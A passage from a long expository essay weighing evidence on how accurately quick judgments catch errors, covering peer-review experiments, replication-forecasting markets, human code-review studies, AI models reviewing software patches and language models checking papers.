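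Reviewers are also busy, usually unpaid and rarely trained. In Martyn's dialogue, the editor says a review takes at least a couple of hours. Socrates points out that the journal gave untrained people a difficult job and then ran a study to show they weren't very good at it. Reviewers might do better with more time or a stronger reason to be careful.

Lack of time doesn't seem to have been the main problem in Schroter's experiment. All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones, yet they named slightly more errors in it. The papers differed, so this is only weak evidence.

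Knowing that the papers belonged to a study could also have made Schroter's reviewers more or less careful. Godlee and colleagues checked for this effect by not telling one group about the study, and they found no significant differences between groups in the number of weaknesses reviewers named.

Selection probably inflated the reviewers' scores. Of the 1,256 reviewers Schroter and colleagues considered, 609 were eligible and agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued, so the averages for the later papers come from a stronger group. All of Schroter's test papers described randomised trials, and reviewers might do better or worse with other kinds of research.

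### When two committees judge the same papers

Disagreement between reviewers can look like further evidence that they miss errors. In the best-known experiments on reviewer disagreement, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, twice sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees.

In 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed about 23% of them, and each again rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

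Committees that accepted the same shares of papers at random would have disagreed about 39% of the time in 2014 and 35% in 2021. Cohen's kappa was therefore about 0.33 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021, roughly twice the mean of 0.17 for individual journal reviewers. Committees would be expected to be more consistent, since each combines several people's opinions.

But the committees were choosing the best papers and accepted only about a quarter of submissions, so they had to reject most of the correct papers. Two committees can easily agree that a paper is correct and still disagree about whether it is new or important enough to accept.

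Suppose 40 of the 882 papers in 2021 contained a fatal error. Both committees might have rejected all 40 and disagreed only about sound papers near the cut-off, or both might have accepted all 40. The overall disagreement rate could be 23% in either case, so it can't show how many errors the committees caught.

People agree much more readily about specific errors than about merit. In a study by Schroter and colleagues, two researchers counted the planted errors that each reviewer named, and their agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When two editors rated the overall quality of the same reviews, their agreement was 0.65. Both pairs were judging reviews rather than papers, but the difference is to be expected, because anyone can check whether a review mentions a planted error such as the biased randomisation.

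Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference programme, later compared the reviewers' scores with citations in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between a paper's score and its later citations. Among rejected papers that eventually appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. But they judged quality by citations, and researchers may ignore a correct paper or cite a wrong one for years.

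## Predicting which published findings will fail to replicate

Social scientists have scored thousands of quick judgments against outcomes that the judges could not influence. Forecasters read about a published finding and estimate the probability that it will replicate, meaning that another team will find the same effect when it repeats the study with new data. Forecasters don't have to identify a mistake. Because some findings replicate and others don't, researchers can count false alarms, which they couldn't do in the planted-error experiments.

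These forecasts are the closest thing to a scored gut judgment, but most forecasters could read the original paper and take their time. They were also predicting the result of a new study, and a finding can fail to replicate even if the original paper contains no mistake.

### Surveys and prediction markets

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four forecasting studies, by Dreber and colleagues (2015), Camerer and colleagues (2016 and 2018) and Forsell and colleagues (2019). Together they cover 103 findings. In each study, researchers first answered a survey and then traded in a prediction market. A contract paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't, and the organisers exchanged tokens for money afterwards. Someone who thinks a finding has a 70% chance of replicating should buy at any price below 0.70, so the final price works as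 a group forecast.

Three of the four projects counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction, meaning one with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. The Forsell project had much larger samples and required a p-value below 0.0001.

The table counts a forecast as right if it was at least 50% and the finding replicated, or below 50% and the finding failed.

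| Study | Findings | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right | Always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber 2015 (psychology) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Camerer 2016 (economics) | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Forsell 2019 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Camerer 2018 (social science) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

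The last column is a slightly unfair standard because nobody knew in advance which outcome would be more common. Still, the economists did no better than someone who predicted success every time, and respondents to the first psychology survey did worse than someone who always predicted failure. The projects are small enough that luck could explain much of the difference between their results.

The markets flagged 31 findings by giving them less than a 50% chance of replicating, and 28 of those failed to replicate, a precision of 90%. But they missed 25 of the 53 failures. Recall was therefore 53% and the false-alarm rate was 6%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 9, far better than the 2.8 for the Spanish doctors' alarm. However, there were only three false alarms, and three more would have halved the ratio.

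Some of the 25 misses may not have been the forecasters' fault. The replications in the two earliest projects had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported. Published effects tend to be exaggerated, so some of these replications probably failed to detect effects that were real but smaller.

### How much comes from the p-value

Among the 103 findings, those with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and the rest only 28% of the time. Using that cutoff alone to predict which findings would replicate would have given the correct answer for 73% of them. The markets, which had many traders and up to two weeks of trading, were also correct for 73%.

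The percentages that Gordon and colleagues report imply these counts:

| Rule for flagging a finding | Failures flagged (of 53) | False alarms (of 50) | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price below 50% | 28 | 3 | 90% | 73% |
| Average survey answer below 50% | 20 | 2 | 91% | 66% |
| Original p-value above 0.005 | 41 | 16 | 72% | 73% |

The p-value rule catches many more failures than the markets but also raises five times as many false alarms. A more lenient cut-off for the p-value would also have produced fewer false alarms, so the markets' lower number doesn't show that the traders knew anything beyond the p-values.

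Vu and Faridani (2026) made a fairer comparison in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* They estimated how large the true effects in a field tend to be, then calculated each finding's chance of replicating using only that estimate and the finding's p-value. Their forecasts had a smaller average squared error than those of the prediction markets.

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports 29 replications, of which 19 succeeded. One team opened its markets at prices calculated from the p-values, and those prices were right 76% of the time. After people traded, the final prices were right 69% of the time. The difference was only two findings, so trading may not have hurt accuracy, but it evidently didn't help much.

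Forecasters do considerably worse without a p-value. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes a project in which 39 participants forecast the results of 22 new tests, most of which examined whether an established theory held in a new setting. There was no original study to repeat, so there was no original p-value. According to Marcoci and colleagues, the markets and the surveys were both right half the time. The small number of tests and their unusual statistics may also have contributed to the low accuracy.

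Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) came closest to testing pure gut judgment, in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*. They asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They recruited the participants from an online work platform, social media and a first-year psychology course. About half read only a short description of each study, and their yes-or-no predictions were right 59% of the time. The others also learned how strong the original evidence was, and were right 67% of the time.

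Implausible claims fail to replicate more often, and ordinary readers can tell to some extent which claims those are. But the strength of the evidence seems to help predict failures at least as much as readers' sense of what is plausible.

Small samples are a warning sign for a related reason. A study with few participants reaches significance only if its estimate happens to be large, so a significant estimate from a small study is usually larger than the true effect. Vu and Faridani found that median sample size explained most of the difference in replicability between the fields they compared.

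Some people who make these forecasts in bulk find them easy. The blogger Alvaro de Menard took part in Replication Markets, a forecasting project described below, and skimmed 2,578 social science papers at about two and a half minutes each. *What's Wrong with Social Science and How to Fix It* (2020), de Menard's essay, argues that predicting replication doesn't require studying the methods deeply, because the weak papers have obvious problems. The p-value results partly support this, since anyone can find a p-value in two minutes. But if most of the weak papers had obvious problems, the markets should not have missed 25 of the 53 failures.

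### The SCORE programme

Replication Markets was part of SCORE, a programme paid for by DARPA, the American military's research agency, to find cheap ways of judging whether research is credible. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the programme drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and that its teams tried to replicate findings from 164 of them. About half of the attempts succeeded.

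Two groups collected human forecasts. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets, and repliCATS used structured discussion. Each repliCATS participant gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the chance of replication, read the other members' estimates and reasons, discussed them, and then estimated again. The organisers used a formula to combine the second estimates.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) scored both groups on 37 replications. Replication Markets was right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%. With so few replications, either figure could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The New York Times (2026) reports a similar result, about three quarters, for 132 replications.

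Mody and colleagues also report AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on a 50% cut-off. It is the chance that the forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen finding that replicated than to a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect ranking gives 1. Both groups scored 0.76.

These results are below the 80–90% accuracy that Twardy (2021), the leader of Replication Markets, had hoped for in *Predicting replicability*. Twardy thought this should be possible partly because the earlier markets had been one-off events in which traders got no feedback. Kahneman and Klein would have agreed that feedback matters. But a replication takes months, so a forecaster can make hundreds of judgments before learning whether the first one was right.

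Forecasts also look weaker across more of the programme's data. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports a median correlation of 0.23 between replication results and the various human and machine forecasts. In the four earlier projects, the correlation between market prices and outcomes was 0.58.

Experience doesn't seem to help much either. Marcoci and colleagues compared 98 people who had training in evaluating social science, mostly graduate students and researchers, with 88 undergraduates. After discussion, individual undergraduates were right 69% of the time and the experienced participants 61%. Someone who always predicted that a finding would replicate would have been right 66% of the time. The two groups did about equally well on a finer measure of how close each probability was to the outcome. Neither experience of research on research nor scores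 on a statistics quiz predicted who would be accurate.

An even more qualified group did worse. Marcoci and colleagues describe a survey of experts about five mouse experiments in cancer biology, none of which replicated. The experts had written about 90 papers on average, but they predicted failure in only 30% of cases.

### Calibration

Forecasters are usually too optimistic. Of the 103 findings, 49% replicated, but the average market price was 63% and the average survey answer was 61%. In economics, the average market price was 75% and the replication rate was 61%.

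This optimism helps explain why the markets flagged so few findings and were usually right when they did. If traders lean towards expecting success, the price falls below 50% only when they have strong doubts. An editor who knew about the bias could treat a price of 60% as a warning, which would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

The experienced forecasters of COVID-19 research predicted that 65% of the findings would replicate, and 66% did. But they had little idea which ones would fail. Their forecasts for individual findings had a correlation of only 0.25 with the outcomes, which could be due to chance with only 29 findings.

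Machine forecasts give a more detailed picture of calibration. In *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) report that three SCORE systems, designed to predict the human experts' assessments, could not tell findings that replicated from those that didn't. The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition, introduced in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams could use language models or any other automatic method.

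The organisers scored the teams with the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores exactly 0.25.

In the first round, ten teams forecast 132 findings and none beat 0.25. Whatever probability a team gave, about half of the findings replicated. The organisers then released those outcomes as training data, and all 15 teams in the second round beat 0.25. The fifth of findings that these teams rated most likely to replicate did so 78% of the time, compared with 33% for the fifth they rated least likely. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* gives the median AUC as 0.53 in the first round and 0.66 in the second, still below the human groups' 0.76 on a different set of findings.

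In the third round only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25, although they still separated the findings fairly well (61% of the top fifth replicated and 29% of the bottom fifth). The main problem was calibration. The findings in this round came from a project on health behaviour, and 46% of them replicated. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had learned to expect a rate about ten points higher. The findings they rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than forecast. There were only 41 findings, but forecasters can evidently keep much of their ability to rank papers and still lose calibration when the mix of papers changes.

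### Does pooling many judgments help?

Pooling judgments works well when people make different mistakes. If seven readers are each right 61% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 73% of the time. With more readers, the figure approaches 100%.

Real forecasters gain much less, because they tend to be wrong about the same findings. In the COVID-19 study, the experienced participants were right 61% of the time as individuals and 64% as groups, while the undergraduates were right 69% of the time as individuals and 66% as groups. After discussion, the accuracy of the experienced groups fell from 69% to 64%, while that of the undergraduate groups rose from 59% to 66%.

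The method of pooling answers affects accuracy slightly. Gordon and colleagues compared methods by the average gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 0.50 for someone who always says 50%. The plain average of the survey answers had a gap of 0.42. The gap fell to 0.39, almost as good as the market's 0.38, when they counted each answer as a yes or no vote and used the share of yes votes as the forecast. Averaging many cautious answers produces a forecast near 50% even when nearly everyone leans the same way, and voting avoids this.

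Part of the markets' advantage may therefore come from bolder forecasts rather than better information. Traders also had little to learn from each other after the start, since 65% of the total reduction in the markets' error came within the first hour. They had already answered the survey, so they had probably made up their minds before trading began. In a later project, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, survey answers and market prices had a correlation of 0.90.

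One way to reduce shared mistakes is to add traders who think differently. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people trade alongside programs trained on 402 earlier replications. The mixed markets matched or beat program-only markets in four fields and did worse in marketing and education. Each field had only five findings, so the differences between fields mean little.

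None of these studies compared a pool of quick readers with one person who spent a day on each paper. The evidence supports pooling judgments as a low-effort way to do better than a typical individual, but it doesn't show how either would compare with a very careful reader.

### A failed replication is not the same as an error

Chance alone can make a replication fail. If a study just reaches significance and its estimate is exactly right, a repeat of the same size has only a 50% chance of being significant, because its result is equally likely to fall above or below the threshold. Most estimates that just reach the threshold are too high, so the real chance is smaller. In experimental economics, Vu and Faridani estimate that it is 25% for an original p-value of 0.05.

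They also calculate how a replication's result should change a reader's beliefs about such a finding. Before any replication, the probability that the true effect is close to zero is 16%. This rises only to 21% if a replication of the same size fails, and falls to 2% if it succeeds. So even when a forecaster correctly predicts a failure, the claim is often true and the replication failed by chance because its sample was small.

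The number of failed replications depends on how researchers define failure. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied thirteen definitions of success to SCORE's replications, and the share that succeeded ranged from 29% to 75%. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) warns against treating a single replication as decisive.

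SCORE also repeated the original analyses on the original data, which is closer to testing for errors in the papers. When authors had shared both their data and their code, 91% of papers gave at least approximately the published result. Calculation errors therefore probably explain only a small part of the failed replications, though authors who share both may be more careful than most. The outcomes of replication, repeating the original analysis and trying alternative analyses were only weakly related, with no correlation above 0.30, so a reader who is good at predicting which findings will replicate may be no better than anyone else at noticing which papers contain a mistake.

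Mathematicians and programmers also have no equivalent of the p-value, which is printed in the paper and predicts whether a finding will replicate about as well as a crowd of experts can. The accuracy of their gut judgments may be closer to the 59% that laypeople achieved from a description alone than to the markets' 73%. But a proof is either valid or not, so a good enough reader could in principle be right every time, whereas chance variation in the new sample limits how accurate any replication forecast can be.

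The high precision of the markets' flags would not carry over either, because about half of the findings failed to replicate. If only 5% of results were wrong, about a third of the flags from a judge with the markets' recall and false-alarm rate would be correct.

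## Code review by people and by models

In code review, one programmer reads a change that another has proposed, called a patch, and either approves it or asks for corrections. The reviewer can usually see everything needed to find a mistake, unlike someone predicting whether a study will replicate. Researchers can therefore plant a flaw in a patch and count how many reviewers report it.

Most of these counts include only errors that reviewers located, not their gut judgments. A reviewer who feels a patch is wrong but can't say why scores the same as one who noticed nothing.

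### Recognising a famous attack

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Of the reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewer received one of two versions of the code at random, and each version failed to check what users typed in, in a different way.

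In one version, the program pasted the user's text into a database command that looked up an employee by ID. An attacker could add "or 1 = 1" to the command, and because that is always true, the database would match every employee. This attack, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks and popular culture. In the other version, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one.

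| Flaw | Reviewers | Found it in the first review | Found it after a warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |

The two flaws have the same root cause and the same kind of fix. The group with SQL injection wasn't reading more carefully either. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug that appeared only in a rare case, and 49% of the SQL injection group found it, compared with 56% of the other group.

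The difference fits Herbert Simon's view of intuition as recognition. The reason people gave most often for catching the SQL injection was that it was common and easy to notice. Those who caught the unchecked number mostly said they habitually check inputs, which is closer to following a checklist than having a hunch.

### What a general warning does

After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind or where. The 80 people who had missed it could look again, and 20 of them found it.

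The warning in effect gave these 80 people a gut judgment that was certain to be right, yet three quarters of them couldn't locate the error. Searching and finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that a suspicion was wrong. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that some code contains a flaw like the unchecked number, and would find it 13% of the time if it were there, as the warned participants did. If the reviewer finds nothing, that estimate should fall only to 46%. For SQL injection, which 46% of the warned participants found, it should fall to 35%.

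In eight of the explanations for missing the unchecked number, the participant had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. These participants were right that the code was vulnerable, but for the wrong reason. In three explanations from the SQL injection group, the participant had noticed the flaw in the first review but wasn't confident enough that it was one, and the warning resolved that doubt.

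The experiment had no group that read the code twice without a warning, so the second reading alone might explain some of the 20 finds. But nobody found the ordinary bug on the second reading, which suggests that the warning mattered more than the extra time.

A later experiment tested this by varying the instructions from the start. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 people 160 lines of code that registered users of a website. The code had two flaws. After a database error, it wrote the user's password and email address to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

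| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

One sentence of security instructions roughly tripled the share of reviewers who noticed MD5, and adding checklists produced no statistically significant further improvement. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio.

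The instruction seems to have worked by directing attention to security, which reviewers don't usually think about first. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) reports a survey of 182 practitioners. Only 9 mentioned security when asked what they look for in a review, but after the survey mentioned it, 111 said they always consider it.

Attention doesn't help someone who lacks the relevant knowledge. Among people who had a checklist and still missed MD5, the most common explanation was that they didn't know enough. One had considered MD5 and "estimated during the review that it was a good choice". A warning can remind reviewers of what they already know, so it should help a gut judgment most when the reviewer has seen similar mistakes.

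### The missing false alarms

Neither experiment included code without a flaw, so nobody knows how many false alarms the warnings would have caused. Reviewers told to look for security problems might report more problems whether or not they are real. Suppose the instruction raises recall from 21% to 61%, as it did for MD5, but also raises the false-alarm rate from 7% to 20%. The team would catch more flaws, but the likelihood ratio of a flag would stay at about 3, so each flag would be no more trustworthy than before.

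Braz and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist, so some reviewers may find more partly because they report their suspicions more readily.

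### What reviewers of Chromium OS missed

Volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code for an experiment may behave differently from people who maintain a real product. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied Chromium OS, an open-source operating system from Google whose developers must review every change. They compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that approved a change containing one.

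Paul and colleagues collected reviews that caught the defect separately from reviews that missed it, as medical researchers do with people who have a disease and people who don't. The size of each group depends on how the researchers searched, so the 58% of reviews in this sample that caught the defect is not the reviewers' recall. Comparing the groups can still show which kinds of defect reviewers tend to catch.

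| Kind of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between tasks that run at once | 109 | 13 |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control over who has access | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

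Paul and colleagues think the difference comes from how much code a reviewer has to understand. A reviewer can learn the names of dangerous functions and spot one in a single line. To see that a program uses memory after releasing it, the reviewer may have to follow that memory through several files. No single line looks wrong, so a quick reader has no cue to react to. Kempe's mistake was hard to see for a similar reason, because each of his two colour swaps was valid on its own.

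The researchers' method of finding reviews probably exaggerates these contrasts. They identified successful reviews by searching the comments for 105 keywords, including the names of several dangerous functions and words such as "race" and "deadlock" that reviewers use for coordination problems. They identified failures by tracing later bug reports back to the changes that caused the bugs. A keyword search easily finds a comment that warns against a dangerous function but misses one that describes an access problem in everyday words.

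Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change touched many directories, and less likely when it was meant to fix a bug. People who had done more reviews missed more, but in the holiday experiment, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the flaw. The results may differ because everyone in that experiment read similar code, whereas experienced Chromium OS reviewers may get the most difficult changes. Experience may also teach them little about security, since they get so little feedback on the flaws they miss.

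### Three models review 90 patches

AI systems now write code faster than people can review it, so some teams have a second AI model check each patch. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three of Anthropic's models in this role: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, listed from most to least expensive.

The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems try to fix problems that users reported in real software, and automated tests check whether each fix works. All 90 patches in the study were for Django, a tool for building websites, and had passed the benchmark's tests. But 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check by the researchers, and the other 35 were correct.

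Unlike the experiments on people, this one can measure false alarms. Each model reviewed every patch three times, at low, medium and high effort. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models saw the user's report and the code, and could write and run their own tests, but had no internet access. They were told to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered, and not for poor style.

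| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
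| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

At every setting, the models accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. All three did better with more effort, although Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium. False alarms hardly increased, except for Haiku at medium effort, so the extra effort apparently made the models better at telling wrong patches from correct ones, not just stricter. Only the Opus part followed a plan registered in advance. Sonnet's improvement from low to high effort narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance.

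Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 gave a concrete input that produced the wrong result or a command the model had run to show the problem, so they were not gut judgments.

Opus at low effort came closest to making gut judgments. Reasoning models normally write out some thinking before they answer, but Opus wrote none in 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews. It approved the patch in all 18, and 12 of those patches were correct (67%). When it approved a patch after some thinking, it was right 21 times out of 52 (40%). It probably skipped the thinking on patches that looked simple, and simple patches are more often correct.

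A quick approval from Opus was therefore some evidence that a patch was correct. The experiment couldn't test quick rejections, because none of the three models rejected a patch without thinking first.

### What a rejection is worth

Across the nine settings, 205 of 495 reviews of wrong patches ended in rejection, as did 27 of 315 reviews of correct ones. That is a recall of 41% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.8.

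In this sample, 88% of the rejected patches were wrong, but only because the researchers had chosen so many wrong patches. By Shen and colleagues' count, the stricter tests fail 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary ones. At that base rate, the reviewers would sort 1,000 patches like this:

| | Wrong patches | Correct patches | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 69 | 71 | 49% |
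| Accepted | 98 | 762 | 11% |
| All | 167 | 833 | 17% |

A rejection would be right about half the time, which is enough to justify looking at the patch more closely but not throwing it away. An acceptance would only lower the chance that a patch is wrong from 17% to 11%.

Results differ widely between settings. Opus at high effort has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, and 66% of its rejections would be right at the same base rate. For Haiku at medium effort, the figures are 1.8 and 27%. The Opus ratio is uncertain, because Opus rejected only two correct patches and rejecting two more would have halved the ratio. The pooled figures are also less certain than 810 reviews would suggest, because the reviews cover the same 90 patches. The pooled figures count 15 answers in the wrong format as rejections.

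Asking several models can catch more wrong patches than asking one, but the models' mistakes overlap. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, with 22 rejected by both. Together they caught 34, or 62%, compared with the roughly 42 they would have caught if their mistakes had been independent. Asking the same model again may be even less useful. When Opus repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews, it gave the same verdict every time.

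Familiarity with the software seems to have led Opus to accept more wrong patches. The official fixes are public, and Opus had evidently seen many of them in training. Given only the user's report, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that it could not have copied from the report. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it could reproduce completely, compared with 31% for the others. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may accept a patch because the patch resembles the fix it remembers. Voevodsky blamed a similar habit for errors that mathematicians overlook. The problems Opus remembered may also have been harder to review.

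### Were the wrong patches really wrong?

The stricter tests are based on the official fix, which can include changes that the original report didn't ask for. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a test, from an earlier version of the benchmark, that required the program to show a warning with exact wording, although the report never mentioned a warning. The developers had settled on the wording in a discussion that the AI system couldn't see. An AI reviewer that accepts a patch without the warning has arguably not made a mistake.

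OpenAI had people screen the benchmark for problems like this, but the stricter tests can bring them back. After the reviews, Shen and colleagues used a model to assess whether the user's report required what each failed test checked. The model's answer was no for 32 of the 55 wrong patches and a clear yes for only 6.

Across the nine settings, the models rejected those 6 patches in 69% of reviews, but rejected the 32 disputed patches in only 35%. So they were much better at catching patches that were wrong beyond dispute, although six patches are far too few for a reliable estimate. Without the 32 disputed patches, every model still catches more wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, but none of the differences reaches the study's threshold for significance. A narrower definition of "wrong" would not necessarily improve precision, because it would also lower the base rate of wrong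 patches.

The text of the reviews also suggests that the disagreement was often about requirements. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that the stricter test checks for but still passed the patch. Counting those as detections would raise recall from 41% to 64%. It would presumably also raise the false-alarm rate, since a model may mention small problems in correct patches too.

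Most of the 27 false alarms also described real defects. In 18 of them, the official fix has the same defect, and in another 5 the defect was outside the scope of the report. Only one described a defect that did not occur. Many of the apparent mistakes came from different ideas of how much the work had to do, as with the mathematicians who disagreed about the integral of 1/x.

The study has other weaknesses. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product that uses an AI model to review code, and Zhang belongs to the same group. Neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate how many wrong patches get through, though a finding that more effort helps might suit them. The researchers changed 11 of the 90 labels after collecting the reviews, but the main conclusions were the same with the original labels. They used Claude models to decide which requirements were real and what each reviewer had noticed. Nobody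 checked these decisions by hand, and the models may have shared the reviewers' blind spots.

### Maintainers who are stricter than the tests

Experienced people judging AI-written code as a whole can be much stricter than benchmark tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared such judgments with test results.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), a system based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to use. They disagreed with the tests on only four patches, since the other 11 had failed the tests too. Only one of those four had a functional error. The others had problems such as missing tests, poor documentation or untidy formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to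 make each of the four usable.

In a larger comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 patches that AI systems wrote for their projects. METR didn't tell them whether a patch came from AI or a person. The maintainers said whether they would accept each patch, gave their main reason if not, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

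The maintainers also read 47 human-written patches the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. If acceptance by the project means that a patch was good, their false-alarm rate was 32%. But they judged these patches to be 90% of the way to acceptance on average, so most of the patches they rejected probably needed only small changes. They also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and a project's standards can change over the years.

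METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after the adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, and the maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests.

The gap greatly affects estimates of what AI systems can do. When tests were used to judge its work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person 50 minutes, but that time fell to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged it. METR warns that such estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length.

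The tests rarely made the opposite error of rejecting a valid patch. The maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found a valid one in only one case. Failing the tests was therefore strong evidence that a patch was unacceptable, and much more informative than passing them.

A maintainer's rejection is a poor measure of error, however, because the code may not work, may break something else, or may only be badly written. The models in Shen's study weren't allowed to reject a patch for bad style, so their false-alarm rate of 9% doesn't show that they were better judges than the maintainers. The gap also varied from 18 percentage points in one project to 43 in another. One maintainer supplied all the verdicts for the project with the largest gap, so the difference could have come from the software or from that person's standards.

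The confidence ratings might have helped separate firm objections from matters of taste, but METR did not report how the ratings related to the verdicts or to the maintainers' reasons.

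## Language models as judges of proofs and papers

A language model can judge a proof or paper by giving an overall verdict, a confidence score, or a list of errors and their locations. A verdict or score resembles a gut judgment if the model has not found a specific mistake. In most tests, researchers ask for a list instead, because they can compare it with known errors.

A model's verdict on a whole paper is of little use to an editor, because models can find something wrong with nearly every paper. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three freely available models judged whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". One of them, GPT-OSS 120B, answered yes for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. The answers depended much more on the model than on the journal. In a spot check, some of the claimed errors were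 not errors, some were trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and some were plausible.

A stronger model doesn't solve this problem. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to examine 2,500 published machine learning papers, and it flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of them. Even if all of those papers do contain mistakes, flagging 99% of papers doesn't help an editor choose which to read closely.

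### Finding errors in papers

The checker's lists of mistakes were more useful than its verdicts. One call to GPT-5 looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, and a second call discards any it judges to be false alarms. Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 mistakes flagged in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes serious enough to change a result or mislead a reader, so about 27% of the flags pointed to a real and serious mistake.

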